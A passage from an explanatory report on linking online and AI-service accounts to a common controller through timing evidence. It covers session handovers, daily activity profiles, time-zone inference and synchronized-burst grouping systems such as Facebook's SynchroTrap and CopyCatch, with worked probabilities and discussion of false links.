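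Session length can also be informative. *Online-offline activities and game-playing behaviors of avatars* (2009) reports 466 sessions in an online role-playing game with a recorded length of exactly 5,000, apparently in seconds. One character's sessions changed from this length to 3,600 on October 12, 2007. A person is very unlikely to stop after exactly the same number of seconds hundreds of times, so a program was probably ending these sessions. Two accounts that share such an unusual length may well be running the same script, but many people can download one script. If both accounts changed to a new length on the same day, that would be better evidence of common control, unless the script's author had sent an update to all its users.

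A long-running agent, a program in which an AI model works through a task in many steps, may go for days without pausing for more than an hour. Its shorter pauses often reflect how long its tools take to run, so they are weak evidence of who controls it. The start of a new task is a more useful session boundary than a pause. A provider may be able to detect it without reading any prompts, because the number of input tokens usually grows during a conversation and drops when a new one begins. If an operator launches agents on ten accounts at once, they will start together but finish at different times because some tasks take longer than others. Starts are therefore more informative than stops for agents, as they are on a network, though for a different reason.

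Providers end some sessions automatically. If a website logs everyone out after eight hours, two users who log in 30 seconds apart and stay that long will also be logged out 30 seconds apart, so the matching ends add no evidence beyond the matching starts. With a 30-minute inactivity timeout, a user who leaves at 17:00 appears to log out at 17:30. An analyst can avoid both problems by using the time of the last request as the end of a session and ignoring any new session that begins only because a timeout ended the old one.

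### Accounts that take turns

If one person uses two accounts in turn, scores such as the mean gap make the accounts look as if they belong to different people, so the analyst has to test directly for a lack of overlap between their sessions.

Say that the accounts have n₁ and n₂ sessions, which last B₁ and B₂ minutes in total, within a period of T minutes. Sessions on the same account cannot overlap each other, but otherwise they fall at random. The probability that the two accounts never overlap is then

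P = (T − B₁ − B₂)^(n₁ + n₂) / [(T − B₁)^n₁ × (T − B₂)^n₂]

The top of the fraction measures how many ways there are to arrange all the sessions without any overlap, and the bottom measures how many ways there are to arrange each account's sessions separately. For two accounts with the same 40 working hours, one week gives these results:

| Sessions on each account | Probability of no overlap | Unrelated pairs without overlap, among 5 billion |
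|---|---|---|
| 3 sessions of 20 minutes | 86% | 4.3 billion |
| 5 sessions of 30 minutes | 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 10 sessions of 30 minutes | 4.6% | 230 million |
| 20 sessions of 30 minutes | 1 in 11 million | 450 |

Sessions from lightly used accounts usually don't overlap anyway, so a lack of overlap is surprising only when both accounts are busy. If one account has 20 half-hour sessions and the other has two, the probability of no overlap is 28 percent.

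More weeks of logs help only if the two accounts have the same working hours. Someone who works in the mornings and someone who works in the evenings will never overlap, however long the analyst watches. The analyst can check for this by shuffling one account's days, swapping Mondays only with Mondays and so on. If the shuffled versions don't overlap either, different schedules are enough to explain the lack of overlap.

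Quick handovers, in which one account starts within a minute after the other stops, are better evidence than a lack of overlap. Two unrelated accounts with 20 sessions each in the same 40 hours a week would have about 0.17 handovers a week from the first account to the second. With five sessions each, they would have about 0.01, and the probability of two or more in a week would be about one in 18,000. Handovers can therefore link accounts that are used too little for a lack of overlap to be useful evidence.

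Northcutt, Ho and Chuang (2015), in *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses*, used a similar idea to find students who cheat with a second account. The student guesses at a question on a throwaway account, clicks "show answer", and then enters the correct answer on their real account. For each question that two accounts had in common, Northcutt and colleagues measured the time from the click to the correct answer. To flag a pair, they required at least a 90 percent probability that the click came first on more than 90 percent of questions, and 90 percent of the gaps had to be shorter than five minutes. By their formula, even a pair with every question in the right order needs at least thirteen questions to meet the first requirement.

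Siblings or roommates who work side by side answer at nearly the same time, but neither is always ahead, so they fail the test of order. A stranger who enrolled a week later may always be behind, but the gaps will be too long. Northcutt and colleagues also required a link through shared IP addresses and excluded addresses with ten or more accounts. They estimated that students had earned 1,237 certificates in this way in 115 courses from Harvard and MIT. They had no independent record of who had cheated, and they acknowledge that a child who guesses while a parent answers a few minutes later would look the same. But many of the flagged pairs had similar usernames, which supports the result. An AI provider would have a harder task because its accounts do not all answer the same list of questions.

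A single permanent switch from one account to another is weaker evidence than repeated handovers, and it may be harmless even if one person controls both accounts. *How to file a good SPI*, an essay by Blablubbs for people who report suspicious accounts on Wikipedia, gives the example of someone who forgets their password and registers again.

### Timing in studies of sockpuppets

Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, used timing to help identify sockpuppets, which are accounts whose controller has at least one other account on the same site. They analyzed 62.7 million posts by 2.9 million users in nine discussion communities hosted by Disqus, a commenting service. Nobody had identified the sockpuppets in advance, so they treated two accounts as having the same controller if, in at least three discussions, both posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each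 other. To avoid linking strangers who shared a network, they first removed the most heavily used 5 percent of IP addresses and the 5 percent of accounts with the most IP addresses. They identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups.

Pairs of sockpuppets posted in the same discussion within 15 minutes of each other 7.8 times on average, compared with 4.28 times for pairs of ordinary users. The rule selected sockpuppets partly for posting close together, so this difference is not independent evidence that they act together. The figure for ordinary users suggests that without the IP address, the 15-minute condition might have linked many strangers who were reading the same news.

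Kumar and colleagues also measured how people switched between accounts. They put the posts from each pair of accounts in chronological order and divided them into runs from the same account. If a person posts five times from the first account, once from the second, four times from the first and once from the second, the first account has runs of five and four, and the second has two runs of one. The entropy of the run lengths is zero when an account has only one run, and it rises as the posts are spread more evenly over more runs. The less active account in a pair usually had higher entropy. People tended to use it between posts from their main account, but they also used the main account alone for longer stretches. The measure doesn't include the time between posts, so a switch after ten seconds counts the same as one after ten days.

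Kumar and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell which of two accounts was the partner of a known sockpuppet. It ranked a random true pair above a random false pair about 91 percent of the time, or 86 percent when it used only activity features. These features included the time between posts, the number of shared discussions and the pattern of replies, so neither figure measures timing alone. The original rule also raised both figures, because it selected pairs that had posted in the same discussions. When the classifier had to decide whether a single account was a sockpuppet, without a known partner, the figure was only 68 percent.

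Many of these accounts' owners were apparently not trying to hide. In 403 of the 1,350 groups that Kumar and colleagues classified, the display names were nearly identical. The accounts in these groups tended to post in separate discussions, perhaps because their owners wanted to keep different interests apart.

Wikimedia (2020), whose projects include Wikipedia, warns that studies of this kind can be misleading because they usually test a classifier on equal numbers of sockpuppets and ordinary accounts. If a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of each group, nine out of ten accounts it flags in such a test are sockpuppets. If only one account in a thousand were a sockpuppet, fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be. Wikimedia therefore decided to build a tool that lists similar accounts and lets investigators judge them. The time of day when accounts usually edited was one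 possible input, but the pages they had edited were more important. In 59 percent of 996 known sockpuppet groups active in 2020, page overlap was enough to connect all the accounts.

For *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) collected 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts in which the same person opened the second account after a ban on the first. Wikipedia's moderators had already identified the common controller using both manual and automated checks. The accounts in each pair never overlap because Niverthi and colleagues selected only pairs that didn't, so the data cannot show how often a lack of overlap would reveal a common controller. It would probably have revealed very little for many of these pairs, because the banned accounts had made a median of 15 edits and had been active for a median of 18 days, and an account with so few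 edits would rarely overlap with a stranger's either.

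## Daily rhythms and time zones

Two accounts that never start a session at the same moment may still be active at the same times of day. Someone who replaces a banned account will probably use the new one at about the same times, because their job and sleep haven't changed. An activity profile is the share of an account's activity that falls in each hour of the day or on each day of the week. Unlike a count of matching sessions, it lets an analyst compare accounts that were active in different months.

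### Building and comparing profiles

To build an hourly profile, the analyst counts the account's events in each hour of the day, usually in UTC, and divides each count by the total:

P(h) = events in hour h / all events

A weekly profile does the same for the seven days, or for all 168 hours of the week if there is enough data. The day of the week depends on the time zone, so 5 p.m. on a Monday in Los Angeles is already Tuesday in UTC.

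One night with 5,000 requests can outweigh months of ordinary use, so counting sessions is usually better than counting requests. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory, 2026) estimates the time zones of Reddit communities from the times of their comments. It handles such spikes by taking the logarithm of each hour's count, then subtracts a 16-day moving average to remove a community's gradual growth or decline.

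Small samples are a bigger problem for single accounts. Suppose two people have identical habits and spread their sessions evenly over the same eight hours. If each has only 20 sessions, their hourly profiles will still differ by about a third on average, so a third of one person's sessions would have to move to another hour to make the profiles equal. With 500 sessions each, the difference falls to about 7 percent. Counting sessions in four-hour blocks reduces the difference for 20 sessions to about 13 percent, but hides whether someone starts at nine or at eleven.

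Smoothing is an alternative to wide blocks. The simplest version replaces each hour's value with the average of that hour and its two neighbors, treating 23:00 and 00:00 as neighbors. Della Negra and colleagues use a more elaborate version, which fits a curve whose ends meet at midnight.

The following invented profiles use four-hour blocks.

| Hours (UTC) | Account D | Account E | Account F |
|---|---|---|---|
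| 00:00–04:00 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 04:00–08:00 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 08:00–12:00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12:00–16:00 | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 16:00–20:00 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 20:00–24:00 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

An analyst can measure the distance between two profiles by adding up the absolute differences between them and halving the total. The distance is 10 percent between D and E and 90 percent between D and F.

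Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P(h) × ln(P(h)/Q(h)) over all the blocks. It is 0.042 from D to E but 0.049 from E to D, so the order matters. From D to F it is infinite, because D is active in blocks where F has no activity. One chance event in an unusual hour could therefore rule out a match, so analysts add a small amount to every block before comparing.

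Both measures compare each block separately and ignore how close blocks are in time. With hourly blocks, an account active only from 9 to 10 is as far from one active only from 10 to 11 as from one active only from 21 to 22. Smoothing reduces this problem too, because it spreads some of each hour's activity into neighboring hours.

### Estimating a time zone

F's profile is D's profile moved eight hours later. If the analyst moves it back, the distance between the two profiles falls from 90 percent to zero. If D's user lives in London and F's user has the same habits, F's user lives in a time zone eight hours behind, for example in Los Angeles.

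The analyst starts with a reference profile in local time, built from accounts whose location is known, and tries all 24 one-hour shifts. The shift with the smallest distance gives the estimated time zone. Places such as India, which is five and a half hours ahead of UTC, need half-hour steps.

But F's user could also live in the same time zone as D's user and work nights. A profile in UTC reflects both a person's time zone and their habits, and no amount of data from one account can separate the two.

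Della Negra and colleagues tested several methods on 1,134 Reddit communities about particular places. One gives a community the time zone of its closest match, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among communities whose time zone is known. Another needs no reference data and assumes that the quietest hour is 4 a.m. local time. If a community is quietest at 09:00 UTC, this rule puts it at UTC−5, New York's time zone in winter. In each of ten trials, a fifth of the communities served as references and the rest as test cases.

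| Method | Exact time zone | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Closest reference community | 74% | 0.48 hours |
| Quietest hour is 4 a.m. | 22% | 1.03 hours |
| Random guess, weighted by how common each time zone is | 13% | 4.63 hours |

The 4 a.m. rule is usually close but rarely exact, because some populations are quietest at 3 or 5 a.m. Smoothing didn't help either method. A few thousand comments, or less than a month of activity, were enough to reach 95 percent of the best performance.

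Some of the largest errors came from communities about places where few of their members live. Tourists and other foreigners write most of the comments about the Vatican, and people outside North Korea write most of those about Pyongyang. A reseller's accounts are likely to produce a similar error, because their profile will show where the customers live rather than where the reseller does. If the customers live on several continents, the estimated time zone may be one where hardly any of them live.

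### Daylight saving, weekends and holidays

A time zone gives only a very rough location. Della Negra and colleagues point out that UTC+1 covers Denmark, Italy and the Czech Republic but also Algeria, Cameroon and Tunisia. The calendar can help distinguish some of these places.

| City | Offset in January | Offset in July | Usual weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | UTC+1 | UTC+2 | Saturday and Sunday |
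| Tunis | UTC+1 | UTC+1 | Saturday and Sunday |
| Algiers | UTC+1 | UTC+1 | Friday and Saturday |

When Italian clocks went forward on March 29, 2026, the start time of someone in Rome who always begins work at nine moved from 08:00 to 07:00 UTC, while that of someone in Tunis with the same habit stayed at 08:00. An analyst can look for this shift in a log by comparing the average time of each day's first session before and after the change. If a person's start time usually varies by about 30 minutes, the difference between two averages of ten working days has a standard error of 13 minutes, so a one-hour shift stands out. If the start time varies by two hours, the standard error is 54 minutes and the shift will probably be undetectable.

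The date of the shift can also help identify the time zone. In 2026 the United States changed its clocks on March 8, three weeks before Europe. A scheduled program that moves by exactly one hour on March 8 is probably running on a computer set to American time, even if its IP address points to another country, while a program scheduled in UTC doesn't move.

National holidays can separate countries that share both a UTC offset and a clock change, such as France and Germany. *Identify from which continent people connect from*, a message on a mailing list of the Tor Project, whose software hides users' IP addresses, quotes a 2006 paper on locating hidden servers that suggests holidays and clock changes "might be evident" in timing data. One holiday is weak evidence. If people outside France are inactive on one weekday in ten anyway, inactivity on July 14 is at most ten times as probable for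 someone in France. Three holidays could raise this ratio to 1,000 if the absences were independent. But the ratio only applies to whether someone is in France, where millions of people take the same days off.

The same data can expose things a provider has no need to know. For instance, activity that follows the Islamic prayer times can reveal a person's religion.

### Crowds are easier to place than individuals

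La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, in *Time-Zone Geolocation of Crowds in the Dark Web*, applied the idea to forums that visitors can reach only through anonymity software. They built a profile from the times of all the posts on a forum and matched it to profiles of users from known regions on ordinary websites. They checked the method on sites whose users' origins were known, then used it to estimate where the visitors to three anonymous forums lived. These estimates described each forum's visitors as a group, and the researchers made no claim about any single visitor. Della Negra and colleagues consider the evaluation limited. They also make no claims about individuals, and they expect that individual estimates would need much more data per person because people's schedules vary so much.

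A crowd's time zone is easier to infer than one person's because its members' unusual habits largely cancel out. If people's bedtimes vary by an hour and a half around the local average, the average bedtime of 100 unrelated people varies by only nine minutes. More data from one person only gives a more precise estimate of their bedtime in UTC. If that bedtime is 03:00 UTC, the person could still be going to bed late in London or early in New York.

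Unusual habits, however, make accounts easier to link. An experiment on an Irish discussion forum shows how much posting habits can reveal in favorable conditions. Researchers took the people who had posted most in 2007, divided each person's posts at random between two artificial accounts, and tried to pair the accounts again. The timing profile for each account combined the hour, the four-hour period, the day of the week, the month, and whether the day fell on a weekend. The table gives the percentage of accounts whose closest match was their true partner.

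| People | Timing alone | Writing style alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 89.6% | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| 4,000 | 70.6% | 44.6% | 75.4% |

A random guess among 4,000 accounts would be right 0.025 percent of the time, far below the 70.6 percent achieved here, but the random split made the task much easier than it would be in practice. Both halves covered the same months, the same vacations and often the same evenings. A replacement account opened after a ban shares none of these with its predecessor, and someone who keeps one account for work and another for private use may have two quite different profiles.

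The result also depended on a large number of posts. In a related test with 200 people, a classifier was given a fifth of each person's posts and had to identify who wrote them. It was right less than 20 percent of the time when each person had 100 posts, over 80 percent with 500, and over 95 percent with about 800. The banned Wikipedia accounts that Niverthi and colleagues studied had made a median of 15 edits, fewer than the 20 posts per person that the classifier had to identify in the 100-post version.

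Real pairs of accounts gave much weaker results. In *Blockchain is Watching You*, Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020) studied Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can see when an address sends a transaction. They took their known pairs from 129 names in a public directory that each had exactly two addresses. For each of these addresses, they ranked the other addresses in a set of 3,321 by how similar their times of use were to its own. This time-of-day profile worked best when it split the day into periods of four to six hours, and it did better than a profile of the fees users chose to pay.

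Methods based on who traded with whom did better than either profile. The best combination of them cut the possible matches for an address by a factor of about three, which would still leave about 1,100 candidates. Time of day alone presumably cut them by less. Many of the addresses had probably sent few transactions, since the minimum was five. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from using real pairs, but the Ethereum result is closer to a provider's search for an operator's second account.

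Béres and colleagues also tried to match deposits and withdrawals in Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' funds to hide where they came from. In its most popular pool, a withdrawal had about 400 possible deposits on average. Assuming that the deposit came less than a day earlier reduced this to about 12. The hours when accounts were used then helped rank the remaining deposits, but most of the narrowing came from assuming a short delay.

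### How much a matching profile is worth

Suppose one account in ten has a profile that an analyst would count as a match for a banned account. An unrelated account then has a 10 percent chance of matching, and the operator's new account has at most a 100 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio is at most ten. If the operator keeps the same hours on a new account only 60 percent of the time, the ratio is six. If the prior odds that a particular account belongs to the operator are 1 in 100,000, a match with a ratio of ten raises them to about 1 in 10,000.

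A match on a rarer profile is stronger evidence. If only one account in a thousand is active mainly between 2 and 5 a.m. local time on weekends, a match on that pattern could raise the same odds to about 1 in 100. Detailed profiles with hundreds of events can be rarer still. Finding the right partner among 4,000 artificial accounts 70.6 percent of the time corresponds to raising the odds roughly ten thousandfold, though only under the conditions of that experiment.

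An analyst can combine a matching profile with matching sessions if the null model for the sessions keeps each account's usual hours. The profile then measures how unusual the shared hours are, and the session count measures how closely the accounts coincide within those hours. If the null model instead scattered sessions over the whole day, the shared hours would count twice.

A mismatch in daily rhythms also doesn't rule out a single controller, since one person can use a work account by day and a private one at night, and a company can staff several accounts in shifts.

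### Office hours in paid campaigns

Office hours are of particular interest in research on political astroturfing, in which a central organizer directs accounts that appear to belong to independent citizens. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, studied 1,008 accounts that South Korea's intelligence service ran during the 2012 presidential election. They expect such accounts to fall silent in the evening. People who post for pay care less about the campaign than its organizer does, and the organizer can count their messages more easily than judge their quality. The organizer may therefore supervise them in an office, or at least hire them for office hours. Once they go home, they have little reason to continue, whereas ordinary users keep posting.

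In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in many other campaigns. They examined 46, including the South Korean one and all those Twitter had disclosed by February 2021. For four campaigns aimed at audiences in six countries, they compared the accounts with random users in the same country and with users of the same hashtags. The campaign accounts posted mostly during office hours and less on days off, while ordinary users were more active in the evening. Participants in a genuine German campaign for COVID-19 vaccination posted at similar hours to ordinary users.

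Across the collection, activity dropped on Saturday and Sunday in campaigns from culturally Christian countries and on Friday in campaigns associated with Muslim-majority countries such as Iran and the United Arab Emirates. An analyst who uses these differences needs to check which days were the weekend in the year being studied, because the Emirates moved their official weekend to Saturday and Sunday in 2022.

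Activity during office hours did not identify the controller in any of these campaigns. Court proceedings revealed the South Korean accounts, and Twitter had already attributed the others. Schoch and colleagues warn that many accounts active mainly during business hours have nothing to do with astroturfing. They detected campaigns by looking for accounts that posted identical messages within a short time of each other.

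Keeping office hours is likely to be even less distinctive on an AI service than on a social platform. Suppose 60 percent of the accounts in paid campaigns keep office hours. If 10 percent of a social platform's ordinary users do too, the likelihood ratio is 6. If half of an AI provider's customers are businesses that keep the same hours, the ratio is 1.2.

If an AI company's threat report describes banned accounts that were active during office hours at UTC+8, those hours would fit a team in Beijing, but also one in Singapore, Taipei, Manila or Perth. Holidays could narrow this down. China often makes some weekend days working days around its long holidays, so a team that works on one of those Sundays stands out. Even then, the hours would point only to a country or a kind of workplace. Showing that one team runs the accounts takes other evidence, such as shared payment details, and so does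 naming the organization behind the team. The same is true of campaigns to copy a model's abilities by sending it large numbers of requests from many accounts.

### Agents that run day and night

AI agents can work while their operator sleeps. If an account sends 10,000 requests a day at an even rate, its hourly profile is flat and can't be used to infer where the operator lives. The profile may also match those of thousands of other automated accounts.

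Less frequent events may still reflect some of the operator's daily rhythm. People often launch tasks when they start work. An agent that needs permission to spend money or delete files may wait until someone approves. If a program fails at 3 a.m. because its key has expired, the operator may not fix it until 9 a.m. A provider can directly record when users log in, create keys or change payment methods. It may have to infer approvals and repairs from signs such as a conversation resuming after a long pause or a run of identical errors suddenly ending.

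The analyst has to separate these events from the rest before building a profile, because ten launches a day would be hard to see among 10,000 requests. At ten launches per working day, collecting 500 takes ten weeks. If one command launches all ten tasks, they count as only one event, and collecting 500 takes about two years.

A daily rhythm may also remain visible in the requests themselves if agents often need help. Suppose an operator leaves ten agents running at 6 p.m., and each runs for an average of four hours before it must wait for a person, with the same chance of stopping at any moment. By 2 a.m. only one or two will still be running, so traffic falls overnight much as it would if a person were typing. If the agents could run for an average of two days, eight or nine would still be running at 2 a.m., and the rhythm would almost disappear. More capable agents should therefore show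 a weaker daily rhythm.

No published work appears to measure how well the timing of launches, approvals or repairs identifies an operator. A provider could test this on customers known to run several projects. It would profile the timing of these events separately for each project, then check whether two projects run by the same person match more closely than two run by strangers in the same time zone. The test would miss some operators who aren't trying to evade detection, because they launch their agents with a scheduler or let one agent approve another's work.

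## Grouping accounts that act in the same bursts

An account pool can contain thousands of accounts, so to act against a whole pool, a provider has to turn matches between pairs of accounts into groups. Facebook built SynchroTrap to do this for accounts that spread spam or made pages look more popular than they were. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the system's design and results.

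Two examples show the behavior this method is meant to detect. In one, 450 accounts uploaded photos advertising diet pills for a week and switched among a few IP addresses. In the other, accounts from a campaign of about 7,000 followed the same Instagram users in batches, with quiet periods in between. Randomly chosen accounts showed neither pattern.

### From actions to groups

SynchroTrap reduces each action to a user, a time and a constraint object. The object can be the source of the action, such as an IP address, or its target, such as the page a user likes. Two users' actions match if they have the same object and happen no further apart than the matching window. SynchroTrap compares only actions of the same kind, because accounts that upload spam photos together may do everything else separately.

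It then calculates how similar two accounts are. If they perform N₁ and N₂ actions in a week and M of these match, their Jaccard similarity is

similarity = M / (N₁ + N₂ − M)

The similarity is 0 if no actions match and 1 if all of them do. Each action can belong to only one match. Otherwise, the bursts of 40 and 38 requests in the invented log of accounts A, B and C would produce 1,520 matches and a negative similarity. Under this rule, they produce 38 matches and a similarity of 38/40, or 0.95.

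Suppose three other accounts start the following sessions in one week. The constraint object is the IP address (X, Y or Z), and the matching window is five minutes.

| Day | Account P | Account Q | Account R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 09:00 from X | 09:03 from X | 09:01 from Z |
| Monday | 14:00 from X | 14:02 from X | |
| Tuesday | 10:30 from Y | 10:31 from Y | 10:34 from Y |
| Wednesday | 16:00 from X | | |
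| Thursday | | 11:00 from Y | 11:02 from Y |
| Friday | | 15:20 from Y | 15:21 from Y |

P and Q match three times. P has four sessions and Q has five, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 5 − 3), or 0.5. Q and R also match three times and have a similarity of 0.5. P and R use different addresses on Monday, so they match only on Tuesday, and their similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14.

SynchroTrap links two accounts if their similarity exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, it would link P to Q and Q to R, but not P to R. It then groups all accounts connected by a chain of links (a connected component), so P, Q and R end up together. This grouping can reveal a pool whose operator never uses all the accounts at once, but a single wrong link can join two unrelated groups.

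The system can also calculate the similarity for one object at a time. Q and R each start three sessions from Y and all three match, so their similarity on Y is 1. This helps with actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in from the same address. A user can like a page only once, so the similarity on a single page is always 0 or 1. Facebook used the overall similarity for likes.

Jaccard similarity is low when one account is much busier than the other. If an operator uses one account 100 times a week and another five times, always together with the first, the accounts' similarity is 0.05. Zhang and Paxson's ratio for network connections, which divides by the smaller number of events, would be 1. Jaccard similarity is therefore less likely than this ratio to link a nearly unused account after one chance match, but more likely to miss the lightly used accounts in a pool.

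Like the scores that Neumann and Ausdemore criticize, Jaccard similarity doesn't show how surprising the matches are. Two unrelated programs that share the constraint object and each send one request a minute will have a similarity of about 1 if the matching window is one minute.

Requiring a shared object greatly reduces the number of comparisons. If each of 10,000 IP addresses serves ten of 100,000 accounts, only 450,000 of the 5 billion pairs share an address. But a few real addresses at Facebook had more than 100,000 users a day, so each alone had about 5 billion pairs. For such addresses, SynchroTrap cuts the log into short overlapping slices and compares only actions in the same slice.

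### One month at Facebook

In August 2013, SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security team inspected random samples of these accounts by hand. Precision is the share of inspected accounts the team confirmed as malicious.

| Action | Constraint object | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a Facebook page | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
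| Following an Instagram user | User followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing a Facebook app | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading a photo | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook achieved this precision partly by discarding groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost all the accounts in larger groups were malicious. An AI provider that used the same minimum would miss an operator with 20 accounts.

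Cao and colleagues don't say how many accounts the team inspected. If it inspected 100 of the accounts flagged for logins and confirmed them all, the true error rate could still be almost 3 percent, which would mean about 17,000 innocent accounts were flagged.

Precision also doesn't measure how many accounts SynchroTrap missed. Its precision would be the same whether 2.2 million accounts took part in such campaigns that month, in which case it found nearly all of them, or 22 million did, in which case it found only a tenth. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a paper on campaigns that copy an AI model through many accounts, cites a test of prompt content that had a precision of 94 to 100 percent but identified only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts.

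Facebook's other systems had missed between 76 and 98 percent of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged for likes, follows and logins. These figures don't measure how many accounts SynchroTrap itself missed. It would be more useful here to know what share of the accounts caught by the other systems SynchroTrap also found. Cao and colleagues say only that it was "a fairly large portion" and withhold the figures as confidential.

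The number of accounts flagged for likes and follows fell after the first month. Cao and colleagues suspect that the spammers couldn't replace their accounts or had paused their campaigns. But the number would also have fallen if the spammers had learned to avoid detection.

These results also don't show how well SynchroTrap identifies common control, because the security team checked whether accounts were malicious, not whether all the accounts in a group had the same controller. If SynchroTrap had merged the accounts of two spammers, its precision would still have been 100 percent. This hardly matters for removing spam, but a provider deciding who has evaded a ban needs to know which accounts share a controller.

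Many of the accounts also belonged to real people. Among the reviewed accounts that had installed malicious apps, only 28.6 percent were fake. Spammers had taken over 42.9 percent with malware and 21.4 percent by tricking their owners. The spammers controlled the synchronized actions, while the owners presumably continued to use the accounts. Facebook reversed the campaigns' actions and responded with CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to distinguish people from programs. An AI provider could face the same situation with stolen API keys. Synchronized requests might correctly link the keys to one thief, but banning the accounts would punish the victims.

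### Why operators synchronize

Cao and colleagues speculate that the synchrony has two economic causes. First, spammers pay for rented computers by use, and a hijacked computer may go offline or have its malware removed at any time, so spammers tend to run many accounts from a few machines within a short period. Second, buyers on freelance websites ask for a certain number of likes or friends within a certain number of days, so many accounts have to act on the same target in that time. Spreading the work over more time or more IP addresses makes it harder to detect but less profitable.

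Saving money on machines is a weaker reason to synchronize accounts on an AI service, because the model runs on the provider's computers. An operator can send requests from thousands of accounts with one cheap server that runs day and night.

Deadlines matter more, because anyone who wants many answers quickly has to use many accounts during the same days, though not necessarily at the same seconds. If each account can obtain 1,000 answers a day, collecting a million to train another model would take 100 days with ten accounts but only five days with 200.

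A reseller has even less freedom, because its customers expect answers right away and it has to send more requests as soon as demand rises. If it distributes them evenly, all the accounts in its pool get busier and quieter during the same minutes. Unlike the accounts in the Instagram campaign, which all did the same thing, these accounts may never send the same prompt, because each customer's request goes to only one of them. If the reseller instead uses one account up to its limit before switching to the next, the accounts are active at different times, and SynchroTrap's similarity score for them could be close to zero.

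### Related methods

CopyCatch, an earlier Facebook system, searches for a whole group instead of building it from pairs. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group as at least n users who all liked the same m or more pages, with the likes for each page falling within one time window. The windows for different pages can be months apart. A looser version also accepts users who match the group on only a set share of the pages.

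CopyCatch starts with a randomly chosen like. It finds other users who liked the same page at about the same time, looks for more pages these users have in common, and uses those pages to revise the list. It repeats this for several rounds. An account has to match on many pages to be in the final group, so one chance match cannot add it.

Facebook investigated 22 randomly selected groups that CopyCatch found in February 2013, and all of them involved deceit. Malicious browser extensions had caused 13 of them, and fake accounts had caused five. As with SynchroTrap, many of the accounts therefore had legitimate owners.

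Beutel and colleagues also tested how much CopyCatch misses by planting 20 attacks in an artificial network with 410 million connections. CopyCatch had difficulty finding attacks by 50 users on 25 pages, the smallest size that met its definition of an attack, but it caught nearly all the users in larger attacks in a single run. It flagged no innocent users. An AI provider could run a similar test by adding simulated account pools to its logs and counting how many its system finds.

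*CatchSync* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2014) detects synchrony in whom accounts follow, without using timing. The researchers studied Twitter and the Chinese platform Tencent Weibo. On Twitter they found three million accounts that each followed exactly 20 users from the same group. CatchSync flags an account if the users it follows have unusually similar positions in the network, and if those positions are rare among users in general. Volunteers labeled 1,000 accounts from each platform as suspicious or normal, and CatchSync's results matched 75.1 percent of the labels on Twitter and 69.4 percent on Weibo. On an AI service, the method would have little to distinguish accounts by, because most of them choose among a handful of models.

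Much of the later research uses co-action networks. Mannocci and colleagues describe four steps: select the accounts to study, link those that did the same thing to the same target, remove weak links, and look for groups in what remains. SynchroTrap largely follows these steps. Other studies often measure the strength of a link by counting shared actions, or give less weight to popular targets, commonly by weighting each target by ln(N/n), where N is the total number of accounts and n is the number that acted on the target. Among 100,000 accounts, a target used by only two has a weight of 10.8, while one used by 50,000 has a weight of 0.7.

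According to Mannocci and colleagues, researchers usually choose the threshold for discarding weak links arbitrarily. Some studies avoid a fixed threshold by keeping only each account's strongest links or by testing statistically which links are meaningful. Researchers then find the groups using either connected components or community detection, which looks for sets of accounts with many links inside each set and few between sets.

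### When a false link merges two groups

If two operators each have 50 accounts, 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs contain one account from each operator. If a rule wrongly links 0.1 percent of unrelated pairs and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false link between the two groups is 1 − 0.999^2,500, or about 92 percent. With connected components, one false link merges the two groups into a single group of 100.

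False links can do even more damage in a large network. Among 100,000 unrelated accounts that each start 20 sessions in the same 40 working hours, the rule of five coincidences a week produces about 130,000 false links, or an average of 2.6 per account. If links fall at random, one giant group forms once the average exceeds one, and at 2.6 it would contain about 90 percent of the accounts.

A rule that requires seven coincidences would make only 340 false links, nearly all of them isolated pairs. About two groups of three would form by chance, and almost certainly none of four or more. Discarding small groups removes almost every error, but it doesn't prevent large groups from merging. Facebook's minimum group size of 200 accounts would exclude two separate groups of 120, but a false link between them would create a group of 240, which would be kept.

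The simplest remedy is a stricter rule for links. To keep the chance of merging two groups of 50 below 5 percent, the rule must falsely link no more than about one in 49,000 unrelated pairs. This will also remove many true links, but a real group can lose most of its links and remain connected. If only a fifth of the links within a group of 50 survive, each account still has about ten on average. If the losses are random, there is less than a 0.1 percent chance that any account loses all its links.

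Another remedy is to add an account to a group only if it links to several members. If the false-link rate is 0.1 percent per pair of accounts, an outside account has a 4.9 percent chance of a false link to at least one member of a group of 50, but only about a 0.002 percent chance of false links to three or more.

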